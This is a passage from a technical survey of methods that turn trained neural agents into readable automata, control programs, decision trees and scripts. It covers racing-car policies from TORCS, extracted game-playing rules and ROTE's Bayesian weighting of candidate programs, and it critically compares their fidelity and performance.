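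They then tried a small transformer trained on strings of balanced parentheses. After only 136 membership queries, the method returned a two-rule grammar that generates exactly the balanced strings. But like its predecessor, the method assumed that the transformer rejects every badly nested string, so it never queried any. When da Silva and Yovine tested the transformer on 78 such strings, it accepted 33, so the grammar did not fully match the transformer.

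They removed the shortcut and ran the method again. This time it made 13,594 membership queries, of which 12,001 were for badly nested strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 (79%) of those. The learning algorithm chose these strings, so this rate doesn't estimate how often the transformer goes wrong in general, but it does show that the transformer hadn't learned to balance parentheses. The machine that included this behavior had 53 states and 259 rules.

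The two-rule grammar was correct about well-nested strings, which the transformer did accept. But a black box that accepted every string would have produced the same grammar, since with only two symbols the well-nested strings are exactly the balanced ones. The result was readable because of the queries the method left out. Without da Silva and Yovine's check, neither the grammar nor the statistical test would have revealed the problem, because the test used the same assumption.

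The transformer in this experiment uses an alphabet of only two symbols. L* has to test every state with every symbol, so for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 53-state machine would need at least 2.65 million table entries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes one way to handle large alphabets. Its method uses recorded runs of a recurrent network, without queries, to learn machines whose transitions cover ranges of inputs and can handle lists of decimal numbers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formally translates the type of transformer used in language models into state machines with numerical weights, but finds that realistic vocabularies are a fundamental barrier to using the translation on practical models.

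Other recent work describes an agent's actions rather than the model's tokens. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small state machines in milliseconds from the recorded actions of language-model agents. The machines can predict an agent's next step, predict failures and trigger an early stop. When used as a memory of how to carry out tasks, they beat an earlier method on all eight datasets tested. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide the abstraction from raw behavior, then applies automata learning to discover an agent's strategy.

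The machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* are "directly-follows" machines, which in their basic form have one state for each kind of action and an arrow from one action to another if the second ever came straight after the first. They are easy to draw and read, but the state records only the latest action, so they can't represent even the two-state program at the start of this section, which tracks whether the number of a's so far is odd or even. And because the data are traces of what agents did, a missing arrow may mean that the agent never takes that step, or only that no one has recorded it yet.

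## A neural racing driver rewritten as a control program

A state machine suits a network that accepts or rejects strings, but a program that imitates a network driving a car needs arithmetic, because the network outputs numbers, such as a steering angle, several times a second. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) and then searched for a short program that imitates it. The network reads 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and the steering. The search uses the network only as a black box, presenting situations and recording its actions, but also needs the simulator and the reward that the network was trained on.

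### The policy language and the sketch

The policy language is small. It has constants, arithmetic, *if* statements and two operations on a sensor's recent readings: *peek* returns one reading, and *fold* combines several, for instance by adding them up. A policy can therefore depend on past readings as well as current ones.

This still allows far too many programs, so Verma and colleagues wrote a *sketch*, a grammar that restricts the form of the answer. It reflects an engineer's guess that a car can be driven by switching between PID controllers. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller pushes a measured quantity towards a target by adding three terms:

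- a multiple of the current error, which is the target minus the latest reading
- a multiple of the accumulated error, here the sum over the last five readings
- a multiple of the latest change, here the previous reading minus the latest one

In the sketch, a program is either a PID controller or an *if* statement that chooses between programs. Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero, or combines several such tests using *and* and *or*. The search selects the sensors, conditions and coefficients. People chose to use PID control, so its appearance in the result is not evidence that the network does anything similar.

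### The search

Verma and colleagues call their method Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). It measures how far a program is from the network on a set H of recorded situations, each of which is a history h of sensor readings:

distance = Σ ‖program(h) − network(h)‖, summed over all h in H

1. The network drives a lap, and the method records the situations and the network's actions.
2. The method builds a pool of programs that act much like the network, tries each one on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward.
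3. The current program drives a lap. For each situation it reaches, the method asks the network what it would have done, and adds the answer to H.
4. The method generates variants of the program by removing parts and regrowing them from the sketch, with shorter variants first. It tunes the constants of each variant and keeps the one closest to the network.
5. The new program drives a lap. If its reward is higher than before, the method returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and returns the previous program.

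Closeness to the network guides step 4, but reward determines the starting point and when to stop. Verma and colleagues write that imitation learning aims to match the expert, whereas their search uses the expert only as a guide to a program with high reward. They use a guide because reward is a poor signal for small edits. Changing one constant can turn a good lap into a crash, while the distance to the network changes more gradually.

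### Why recordings of the network are not enough

Step 3, which Verma and colleagues call input augmentation, is essential. The network doesn't drive into walls, so recordings of its laps don't show how to steer away from one. A slightly inaccurate copy soon has to do this. When they left the step out, the search ran for twelve hours on each of two tracks without finding a program that could finish the track.

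Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had analysed the general problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A learner that errs on a share ε of the situations the expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own, because each mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. They cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula, which gives about 29 expected mistakes for an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, compared with one if errors were independent.

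Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), on which Verma and colleagues based input augmentation. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. With ordinary training, more laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. The kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of DAgger with about 1,000 examples each.

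The need for DAgger varies with the task. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) converts trained networks into Prolog programs, which are lists of logical rules. On Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part arm, small errors tend to correct themselves, and programs learned from fixed recordings did almost as well as those learned with DAgger. The DAgger programs scored −85.1 and −84.7 at two levels of detail, against −84.3 for the network. On a lunar-landing task, DAgger was necessary. Imitating only short stretches of behaviour also limits the damage, because errors have less time to build up.

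DAgger therefore needs queries as well as traces, since the expert has to answer questions about situations it would never have got into.

### Reading the acceleration program

Verma and colleagues print the program that controls acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of the two tracks. Its two branches have the same coefficients and differ only in the target, so this shorter version computes the same thing:

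```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of (target - rpm) over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm)
```

The condition tests whether the car is in the middle of the track. In TORCS, the track position is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges. The car's position has to be within 0.001 of 0, which is 5 millimetres from the centre on a track 10 metres wide. When it is, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it aims for 0.40.

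The first term increases the throttle as the engine speed falls further below its target. Off the centre line, with the engine steady at 0.30, it contributes 0.397, or about 40% of full throttle. The second term adds only 0.005 here and never has much effect. The third term counteracts changes in engine speed. If the speed has just risen by 0.01, this term subtracts 0.49, which makes the total negative, and the simulator treats a negative total as no throttle.

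The matching steering program is a single PID controller without conditions. It reads only the track position and steers towards the centre line. Together, the two programs use two of the 29 sensors. They ignore the sensors that measure the distance to the edge of the track ahead, so they can't detect a bend in advance. They hold a modest engine speed everywhere, slightly higher when the car is perfectly centred, and correct the car's position after it has drifted.

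It is harder to tell from the text whether the condition matters, because that depends on how often the car comes within a few millimetres of the centre. A separate search without *if* statements gives some idea. Its program took about six seconds longer per lap on Aalborg, but only 0.04 seconds longer on the easier track, CG-Speedway-1. The method is supposed to prefer the program with fewer *if* statements when lap times are within a second, yet the published program for the easier track has one. Presumably the main search never found the simpler program.

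### Lap times

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.27 s | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without *if* statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without the network | 2:07.09 | timed out |
| Search without input augmentation | timed out | timed out |
| Search without the sketch | timed out | timed out |

"Timed out" means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race. The network and the sketch were therefore both necessary in practice, at least on the harder track. The program's laps take 13% longer than the network's on the easy track and 45% longer on Aalborg.

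### A different driver

The program steers more smoothly than the network. The standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. It also tolerates faulty sensors better. When Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position readings half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and the program after 1,976 metres, even though the program uses only those two sensors.

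The largest difference was on tracks that neither driver had seen during training.

| Unseen track | Network | Program, time per lap |
|---|---|---|
| CG Track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

These are good reasons to let the program drive, but also reasons not to treat it as an explanation of the network. Steering commands run from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.90 means that the network spent much of its Aalborg lap steering near its limits. That is probably its most conspicuous habit, and the program doesn't have it. Someone who used the program to predict the network's behavior would also wrongly expect the network to complete a lap of E-Road.

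Verma and colleagues report reward, lap times and smoothness, but not the finished program's fidelity to the network. They could easily have reported it, since the search computes a distance to the network at every round. Without that figure, the program mainly shows that a driver that reads two sensors and never looks ahead can lap Aalborg in under two minutes and forty seconds. It does not explain how the network laps nearly fifty seconds faster.

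Even the success on unseen tracks may have little to do with being a program. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the program coped because it drove slowly, so they trained new networks with half the usual reward for speed along the track. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track, with an average lap of 1:17, slower than the program. Of those 13, 76% also finished one unseen track and 69% the other. On Aalborg, only four of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all four then finished both unseen tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would crash too if the search were better at maximizing speed. On this account, the restrictive language helped the program generalize by keeping it slow.

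Verma and colleagues proved two properties of the program, but the proofs don't carry over to the network it imitates. Using verification tools, they showed that if the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A reader can get nearly the same figure by hand, since the engine-speed terms contribute at most 0.32 and a switch between the two targets adds 0.16. Verma and colleagues also proved that steering commands never exceed 101.08 in size, though they admit this is of little use because the simulator clips the commands anyway. Both results hold for every possible input to the program. The network, which had three layers of 600 units, was too large for the verification tools of the time.

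### Weighting the decisions that matter

A program too simple to copy the network everywhere has to get some situations wrong. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed choosing which ones by how much a mistake would cost. Their method, VIPER, produces decision trees, which are nested *if* statements with an action at the end of each path. It follows the DAgger loop, but before fitting each tree it resamples the data so that a situation s appears in proportion to

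V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a

V(s) is the expected total future reward if the network keeps control from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the car, paddle or robot first takes action a. The difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action. It is large just before a crash and close to zero when the choice of action barely matters.

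VIPER therefore needs access to the network's value estimates, or at least to its action probabilities, from which Bastani and colleagues derive a substitute for those estimates.

The extra information makes the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, the figures were 127 and 3,459. A 769-node tree is small for a verification tool but long for a human reader. The network plays from screen images, while the tree receives seven numbers such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree can't show which features of an image the network uses.

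Bastani and colleagues also prove that a policy with higher fidelity to the expert can perform worse. Their example amounts to a corridor with the agent in the middle. A trapdoor near the left end leads to a prize of 30, and the right end has a prize of 29.5. (The numbers are one instance of their general construction.) The expert walks left and takes the trapdoor. A policy that always goes left matches the expert at every step except at the trapdoor, which it walks past, and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right earns 29.5 despite differing from the expert almost everywhere.

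The first policy scores higher under plain imitation. It predicts where the expert will go next far better than the second does, but it makes one mistake with serious consequences. The second policy is the better replacement for the expert, and it scores higher under VIPER's weighting.

This gap appeared in a simplified version of Pong, where the network and a 31-node tree extracted from it both achieved the maximum score, averaged over 50 games. A solver then searched all starting positions and found one from which the tree can lose, because the paddle swings back and forth near the edge of the screen and may miss the ball. The network did not have this flaw, though Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it had others. They repaired the tree by adding one rule at the top and proved that the repaired version never loses. Anyone who finds a bug in an extracted program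 therefore needs to check whether the original shares it, and fixing the program does not change the original.

### Alternating between network and program

NDPS and VIPER both imitate a network that has finished training. If the programming language can't express what the network does, the resulting program may be far worse than the best one the language can express. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with PROPEL, which starts with a program, adds a small neural correction to its output, and trains the correction by reinforcement learning. It then searches for a new program that imitates the corrected driver, discards the correction and repeats.

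They ran each method 25 times on five tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed.

| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 78.82, 24% | 89.71, 28% | 101.06, 40% | no median, 68% | no median, 92% |
| NDPS program | 108.25, 24% | 126.80, 28% | 163.25, 40% | no median, 68% | no median, 92% |
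| PROPEL program | 93.67, 4% | 119.17, 4% | 147.28, 12% | 124.58, 16% | 256.59, 16% |
| VIPER tree | 83.60, 24% | 87.53, 28% | 110.57, 40% | no median, 68% | no median, 92% |
| PROPEL tree | 78.33, 4% | 79.39, 4% | 109.83, 16% | 118.80, 24% | 236.01, 36% |

NDPS and VIPER have exactly the same crash rates as the network, which suggests that they had no good driver to imitate when the network failed to learn the track. PROPEL could start from a slow hand-written controller instead, and its programs usually finished. They also did better than the networks on unseen tracks, though the result was less impressive than in 2018. Across 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, PROPEL's programs finished at least half of their runs in ten pairings, and the networks did so in two.

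PROPEL produces readable drivers, but it can't be used on an existing black box because it has to train the neural part itself. Each round also changes the driver being imitated, so there is no fixed agent for the final program to match.

One of its acceleration programs closely resembles the 2018 program for Aalborg. It aims for an engine speed of 0.45 near the centre of the track and 0.39 elsewhere, with coefficients of 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. The 2018 program had targets of 0.44 and 0.40 and coefficients of 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. The two programs came from different procedures and separately trained networks. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the task and the permitted form of program largely determine the result, though the networks may also have had something in common.

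By 2025, researchers could synthesize control programs without first training a neural agent. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the structure of a program while a separate optimizer tuned its constants, with reward as the only guide. Tuning the constants separately raised the score on a simulated four-legged robot from 62.1 to 181.3. These programs are as readable as the racing ones, but they do not explain an existing agent.

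### Later methods for imitating a trained agent

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, so it does not have to keep querying the agent as VIPER does. Like VIPER, it still needs the agent's value estimate for every possible action, which the recordings must include. It uses these values to focus on high-stakes decisions when fitting a linear rule. On a version of the pendulum-balancing task where small errors quickly lead to failure, this gave higher and steadier scores than imitating the actions alone. On a task where small errors hardly matter, plain imitation was enough.

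They also applied it to a trading agent built from many decision trees. The resulting linear rule was to buy if the volume of the best current offers to buy exceeded the volume of the best offers to sell, and to sell short if the reverse was true. In a simulation without transaction costs, the rule made satisfactory profits compared with the agent. It is therefore plausible that the agent relied on the same signal, but similar profits don't establish this, for the same reason that similar lap times wouldn't.

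*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) reports fidelity and performance separately, which makes its results easier to interpret. The method needs only queries and a simulator. It divides the possible situations into regions with straight boundaries and fits a linear formula in each. Its DAgger loop keeps the situations in which the rules and the network clearly disagree, so it collects counterexamples much as the synthesis methods do. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the network. The force is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x is the car's position and v its velocity.

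Across nine control tasks, the extracted rules generally imitated the network with less error than standard decision trees, and were usually smaller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a lower error did not always mean a higher reward, because small deviations can build up.

They also used the rules to study the network itself. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so a good rule for falling to the left should also work for falling to the right when mirrored. They overrode the network's decisions with mirrored rules in selected regions and measured the reward. On a task that involves balancing two linked poles, the best override increased the reward by 5%, so the network had evidently been handling some situations worse than their mirror images. This conclusion doesn't depend on the rules being faithful to the network, because the test compares the network's reward with and without the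 override.

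## Game-playing agents explained in short stretches

The racing programs had to drive whole laps, but Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, looked for programs that only had to cover short stretches of play. They recorded trained agents playing simple games, cut up the recordings, and searched for a program that reproduces every action in each stretch. They argue that code recurring across many of these programs can be used to infer which concepts the agent has learned. To imitate an agent, the method needs recorded traces and a copy of the game in which to run programs, but no queries, value estimates or rewards.

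One agent learned to find the exit of a maze. It sees a five-by-five patch of cells and can move forward, turn left or turn right. The other two play simplified Atari games on a ten-by-ten grid. In Asterix, the player collects gold and avoids enemies. In Space Invaders, the player shoots aliens and dodges their bullets.

### The language and the curriculum

The programs use a small language based on Lisp, which writes each operation in front of the things it applies to. This one turns left at a wall and otherwise moves forward:

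```
(if (eq-obj? (get map 2 1) wall-obj) left-action forward-action)
```

*get* reads a cell of the grid, and *eq-obj?* tests whether it contains a given object. The maze view turns with the agent, so cell (2, 1) is always directly ahead. Other operations compare directions or coordinates and combine conditions with *and*, *or* and *not*. A program chooses each action from the current view alone, with no memory of earlier steps. If the agent remembers where it has been, which would help in a maze, no program in this language can match it in every situation.

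The search starts with stretches of three actions. After each round, it moves on to longer stretches if the programs found so far imitate at least 10% of the data, and it stops after two rounds in a row without an increase in length. This gradual lengthening is necessary. In a workshop version of the work, *Towards Explainable Decision Making with Neural Program Synthesis and Library Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023), no method could imitate any of 14 complete maze runs, which were 18 to 145 steps long. Cutting the runs into 229 stretches made it possible to find some solutions and build on them.

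Eberhardinger and colleagues compared four synthesizers:

- Enumerative search tries programs in order of probability, which favours short ones, and gives up after 12 minutes.
- DreamCoder adds a neural network that predicts which operations a stretch is likely to need, so that the search reaches promising programs sooner. It also learns a library.
- CodeT5 is a language model for code. Eberhardinger and colleagues trained it on 50,000 random programs and the behaviour each produced in the game. It reads a stretch as text and writes 100 programs for the maze or 500 for the Atari games.
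- LibT5 is CodeT5 with DreamCoder's library learning.

### Library learning

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) extends its own programming language as it solves problems. It cycles through three phases: searching for programs that solve the current tasks, turning recurring code in the solutions into named functions, and training its network on past solutions and on random programs written with the new functions.

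DreamCoder minimises the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten with it, so it adds a function only if that shortens the total. The test for a wall ahead, *(eq-obj? (get map 2 1) wall-obj)*, has six symbols, so writing it out in 20 programs takes 120. Defining it once and calling it by name with the map as input takes 6 + 20 × 2 = 46. If only one program contains the test, defining a function for it increases the total length. DreamCoder also rewrites programs in equivalent forms, so it can find shared code in programs that look different.

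After working through 109 list-processing tasks several times, DreamCoder wrote a program that sorts a list with five function calls, one of which finds the nth largest number. Ellis and colleagues calculate that the same program takes 32 calls in the language DreamCoder started with, and that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

### Results by game

The accuracy measure pools all the programs that a method has synthesized:

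accuracy = stretches that at least one program in the pool reproduces in full ÷ all stretches

The test stretches came from new runs of the same agents. Eberhardinger and colleagues lengthened them until no program fitted.

| Game | Comparison of the synthesizers | Functions learned: DreamCoder / LibT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | The two search methods imitated stretches almost twice as long as the language models did | 17 / 27 |
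| Asterix | All four performed similarly | 4 / 8 |
| Space Invaders | LibT5 did worse than the other three | 15 / 23 |

The longest stretches that any method imitated had about 50 actions, while a complete game can last 1,000 steps.

Library learning helped the language model in the maze and hurt it in both Atari games. In Space Invaders, LibT5 complicated its programs by using library functions even where the basic operations would have been simpler. Eberhardinger and colleagues suspect that retraining on the larger language also made the model forget how to solve stretches it had solved before.

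In the workshop version, which covered only the maze, the ranking was reversed. LibT5 imitated the most stretches and the longest ones, up to 30 actions, and both search methods were far behind. Between the two versions, Eberhardinger and colleagues changed the language so that every comparison involves a cell on the map, and started the curriculum at three actions instead of five. It isn't clear which change reversed the ranking, but the reversal, with the same kind of agent in the same maze, suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

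### Reading a learned function

The most detailed example is a program that DreamCoder found for a stretch of 24 actions in the maze. It consists of one call to a library function, *f5*, which contains five other learned functions nested inside one another. Untangled, the program does this:

```
if the cell ahead is a wall:
    turn left
else if the cell ahead is empty,
        and the cell to the left is empty,
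        and the cell three ahead and two to the left
            is empty (or, when facing direction 3, is the goal):
    turn left
else:
    move forward
```

Eberhardinger and colleagues show the reasoning by highlighting the cells that the program checks at each step. They treat these cells as responsible for the agent's choice.

Parts of the program make sense as maze-running, such as turning at walls and sometimes taking an opening on the left. The condition on the distant cell is harder to explain, but it may make up for the program's lack of memory. After the agent turns left into a side passage, the corridor it came from is on its left, so a simple rule of taking every left opening would turn it again. The distant cell could happen to distinguish the two situations in this stretch. The agent itself might distinguish them using its memory or something else entirely, and the program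 would look the same.

### Whether the program describes the agent

Many different programs can fit a short stretch of play. Eberhardinger and colleagues illustrate CodeT5's text input with five steps of a maze run, in which the agent turns left three times and then moves forward twice. The rule "turn left at a wall, otherwise move forward" fits all five steps. So does "move forward when facing direction 1, otherwise turn left", which doesn't depend on the maze layout. The wall rule also fits if, instead of the cell ahead, it checks the far right corner of the view or the cell one ahead and two to the right. All of these programs reproduce the agent's actions, but each would highlight a different reason for them.

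The accuracy measure doesn't penalise this. A pool containing only "always turn left" and "always move forward" would score 100% on single actions, as long as the agent never turned right. If a program chose between left and forward by coin flips, it would match a given three-action stretch one time in eight, and among 100 such programs at least one would almost certainly succeed. For a 24-action stretch, each program's chance is about one in 17 million. Real mazes are more predictable than coin flips, since a single "move forward" covers any straight corridor, but longer stretches are still much better evidence. Even then, accuracy measures whether some program in the pool fits the actions afterwards. A reader still wouldn't know which program to use to predict the agent's next move, so accuracy isn't fidelity in the usual sense.

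Recurring code may also come from the synthesizer rather than the agent. In the workshop version, all the programs imitated the same agent, but those from the search methods always checked cell (0, 0), two cells to the agent's left, while those from the language models often checked the cell ahead. Eberhardinger and colleagues conclude that the search methods had failed to represent the agent's decision process. That is plausible, but it relies on a person's idea of what a maze runner should pay attention to, when the programs were supposed to show what the agent pays attention to. LibT5's library had 114 functions, compared with seven and three for the search methods, but many of LibT5's functions were duplicates. Three of them, for example, were written differently but all turned left if there was a wall ahead.

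A pattern is more convincing if it appears with every synthesizer. None of the functions in the three workshop libraries uses the right turn, and in the printed five-step example the agent makes three left turns where one right turn would have been enough. The agent may have learned never to turn right, or stretches with a third action may have been harder to solve, since the libraries contain code only from solved stretches. Counting the right turns in the recordings would settle this without any program synthesis.

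The game can also produce recurring code. Any agent that gets through a maze has to react to walls, so a function that tests for a wall ahead reveals little about a particular agent. The 2023 experiments used one trained agent per game, so they can't separate an agent's habits from the demands of the game. Comparing libraries from several agents would help to separate them. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) developed measures suited to this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. They also imitate agents, learning logical rules from recorded runs, and they measure how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. Two further measures compare the wording and the meaning of the rules for different agents, or for one agent at different points in training. People still choose the vocabulary of the rules, so the comparison can show only differences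 that this vocabulary can express.

Eberhardinger and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "can be incorrect" because the programs imitate only parts of a run, and say that programs for longer stretches are more reliable. They present the work as a foundation for extracting a program that covers the agent's whole policy.

### Longer stretches with genetic programming

The next step, *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2024), again imitates a trained maze agent. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, here 1,000, and repeatedly changes parts at random, swaps parts between programs and favours the fittest. For a program that reproduces m of N stretches, fitness is

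1 / (1 + N − m + 0.025 × size)

Forty extra symbols therefore carry the same penalty as failing to reproduce one stretch. Each score is for a single program, which must reproduce many stretches to do well. Such a program is closer to a policy than a pool in which every stretch can have its own program, although the published accuracy comparison still uses the 2023 measure.

Genetic programming keeps its population when the stretches get longer, whereas the earlier search methods started again from nothing. It worked through stretches of three to nine actions in about 14 minutes, compared with 208 for enumerative search, 295 for DreamCoder and 534 for LibT5. It was less accurate than the two search methods on stretches of up to about 35 actions but did best on longer ones, and it imitated stretches twice as long as DreamCoder could. Some were longer than 80 actions, the median length of the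 14 complete runs in the workshop version, so a program for a whole run was feasible, though a single program for all runs was not.

Library learning, now with a faster tool called Stitch, mostly helped on stretches of 10 to 80 actions and hurt beyond that. Without a limit on the number of functions, the search didn't reach 45 actions. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest that functions learned from short stretches may encode false explanations, which misdirect the search on longer ones. One of the first five functions was the test for a wall ahead.

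### A test on agents with a known method

*Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that play Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect 4 by minimax, which looks ahead through possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Knowing how the agents decide makes the explanations easier to check. The researchers again imitated the agents using only recorded positions and moves. Genetic programming evolved small programs that detect board patterns, and a decision tree used those patterns to predict the move.

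For Tic-Tac-Toe, the tree built from 319 recorded moves used 21 pattern programs. On one path, the tree checks that the player holds two squares in the first column and that the third is empty, and then plays there. A person might give the same sensible reason for the move, but the agent found it by looking ahead, and nothing in its procedure corresponds to a test for two in a column. The explanation can therefore be right about when the agent makes the move but wrong about how the agent chooses it. For Connect 4, the tree needed 379 pattern programs, and Eberhardinger and colleagues found it incomprehensible.

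### Programs learned from reward or from people

Programs that play whole games are easier to obtain if they don't have to match an existing agent. In *From Code to Play* (Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote complete Python players from a description of the rules, then revised them according to the game score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best programs for Asterix and Space Invaders, which scored 11.4 and 29.1 points. The Asterix program moves toward gold while checking for enemies and the trails that show their direction. Because these programs were developed from reward rather than an agent's behavior, they can't explain the agents from 2023, even on the same games.

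*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) took both approaches in separate experiments. In the chess experiment, which imitates people, the method learned logical rules from 1,297 moves by beginners in online games. Each rule suggests a move when certain features are present, such as a piece attacking a particular square. On 100 other positions, the rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did, based on a distance between moves computed with the chess engine Stockfish 14. Random play is a low bar, and the distance may also be a weak measure of fidelity. If it reflects the engine's evaluation of each move, a rule could score well by choosing a different move of similar quality.

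The other experiment used reward to learn programs in Karel, the language Hajipour and colleagues used for their black boxes. A transformer trained on 50,000 programs wrote new ones for six tasks, such as climbing stairs or finding a marker in a maze. It matched or beat an earlier method, LEAPS, on five of them. It tried between 28 and 63 programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. The experiment had no agent to recover, so the results measure only performance. Krishnan and colleagues want players to learn from such strategies, but they leave it to future work to test whether people can understand them.

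## People and AI agents modelled as scripts from observation

Eberhardinger and colleagues produced pools of programs but left open which program a reader should trust to predict the agent's next move. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called ROTE. (Kunal Jha is not the Jha of the malware work.) After about 20 observed steps, a language model writes 30 Python programs that could explain what the agent did, and ROTE weights each program by its probability. The method uses only traces, without queries or rewards.

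Modelling agents as scripts assumes that much everyday behaviour follows a script. For example, "wait for the green light, then go" is usually enough to predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing, even if the pedestrian's destination is unknown. The two usual alternatives are behaviour cloning and inverse planning. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to copy recorded actions, which requires a lot of data. Inverse planning infers an agent's goals and beliefs and uses them to predict its actions. It needs less data but a lot of computation for every prediction.

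### Weighting the programs

Write λ for a candidate program and h for the trace, made up of observations o_i and actions a_i. Bayes' rule gives each program a weight:

P(λ | h) ∝ P(λ) × Π P(a_i | o_i, λ), multiplied over all steps i

P(λ) is the prior, the program's weight before the trace is taken into account. The other factor measures how well the program predicts the trace. ROTE's programs are meant to always take the same action in the same state, so without a noise model, a single unexpected action would rule a program out. The noise model gives probability 1−ε to the predicted action and divides ε equally among the other actions.

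With five actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has probability 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. When one program predicts a step correctly and another doesn't, the first program's weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.025 = 36 relative to the other's. Steps that both get right, or both get wrong, don't change the ratio. Suppose "walk to the green block" starts with ten times the weight of "patrol the wall clockwise". One step that only the patrol program predicts correctly puts it ahead by 3.6 to 1, and a second puts it ahead by about 130 to 1.

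Jha and colleagues justify a preference for short programs with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Their algorithm applies this preference indirectly, without measuring length. The prompt asks for concise code, and the prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer programs usually have lower priors because every extra token multiplies the prior by a number no greater than 1. If the average factor is 0.9, 100 extra tokens count against a program about as much as three wrong predictions in the example above. But a long program made of familiar phrases can still have a higher prior than a short, unusual one.

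This isn't a prior in the strict sense either, because the language model has already read the trace when it writes the program. The trace therefore counts twice, in the prior and in the fit, which probably makes the weights overconfident. Unlike Chan and Cotterell's weights, ROTE's don't correct for this kind of bias.

ROTE refines its set of programs with Sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that keeps a population of hypotheses, reweights them as evidence arrives and replaces the unlikely ones. When a program gets none of 20 observed steps right, the language model writes a replacement, at most twice. This improved early predictions when the population was small and made less difference as the population grew.

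To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs on the current observation and adds up their weighted predictions. Suppose three programs have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first predicts "up" while the other two predict "left". With the same noise model, "left" gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.55 and "up" gets 0.375, so ROTE predicts "left" even though the highest-weighted program predicts "up". In practice, accuracy was about the same with the top 1, 10 or 30 programs, probably because factors like 36 soon put most of the weight on very few of them.

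### Scripted agents, people and household robots

For the first test, Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs for ROTE to find. Each controls an agent in Construction, a grid world with walls and coloured blocks where an agent can stay, move in four directions or interact with a block. Some agents patrol in a fixed pattern, and others use a search algorithm to fetch blocks. ROTE took the start of a run as input and predicted about the next ten actions.

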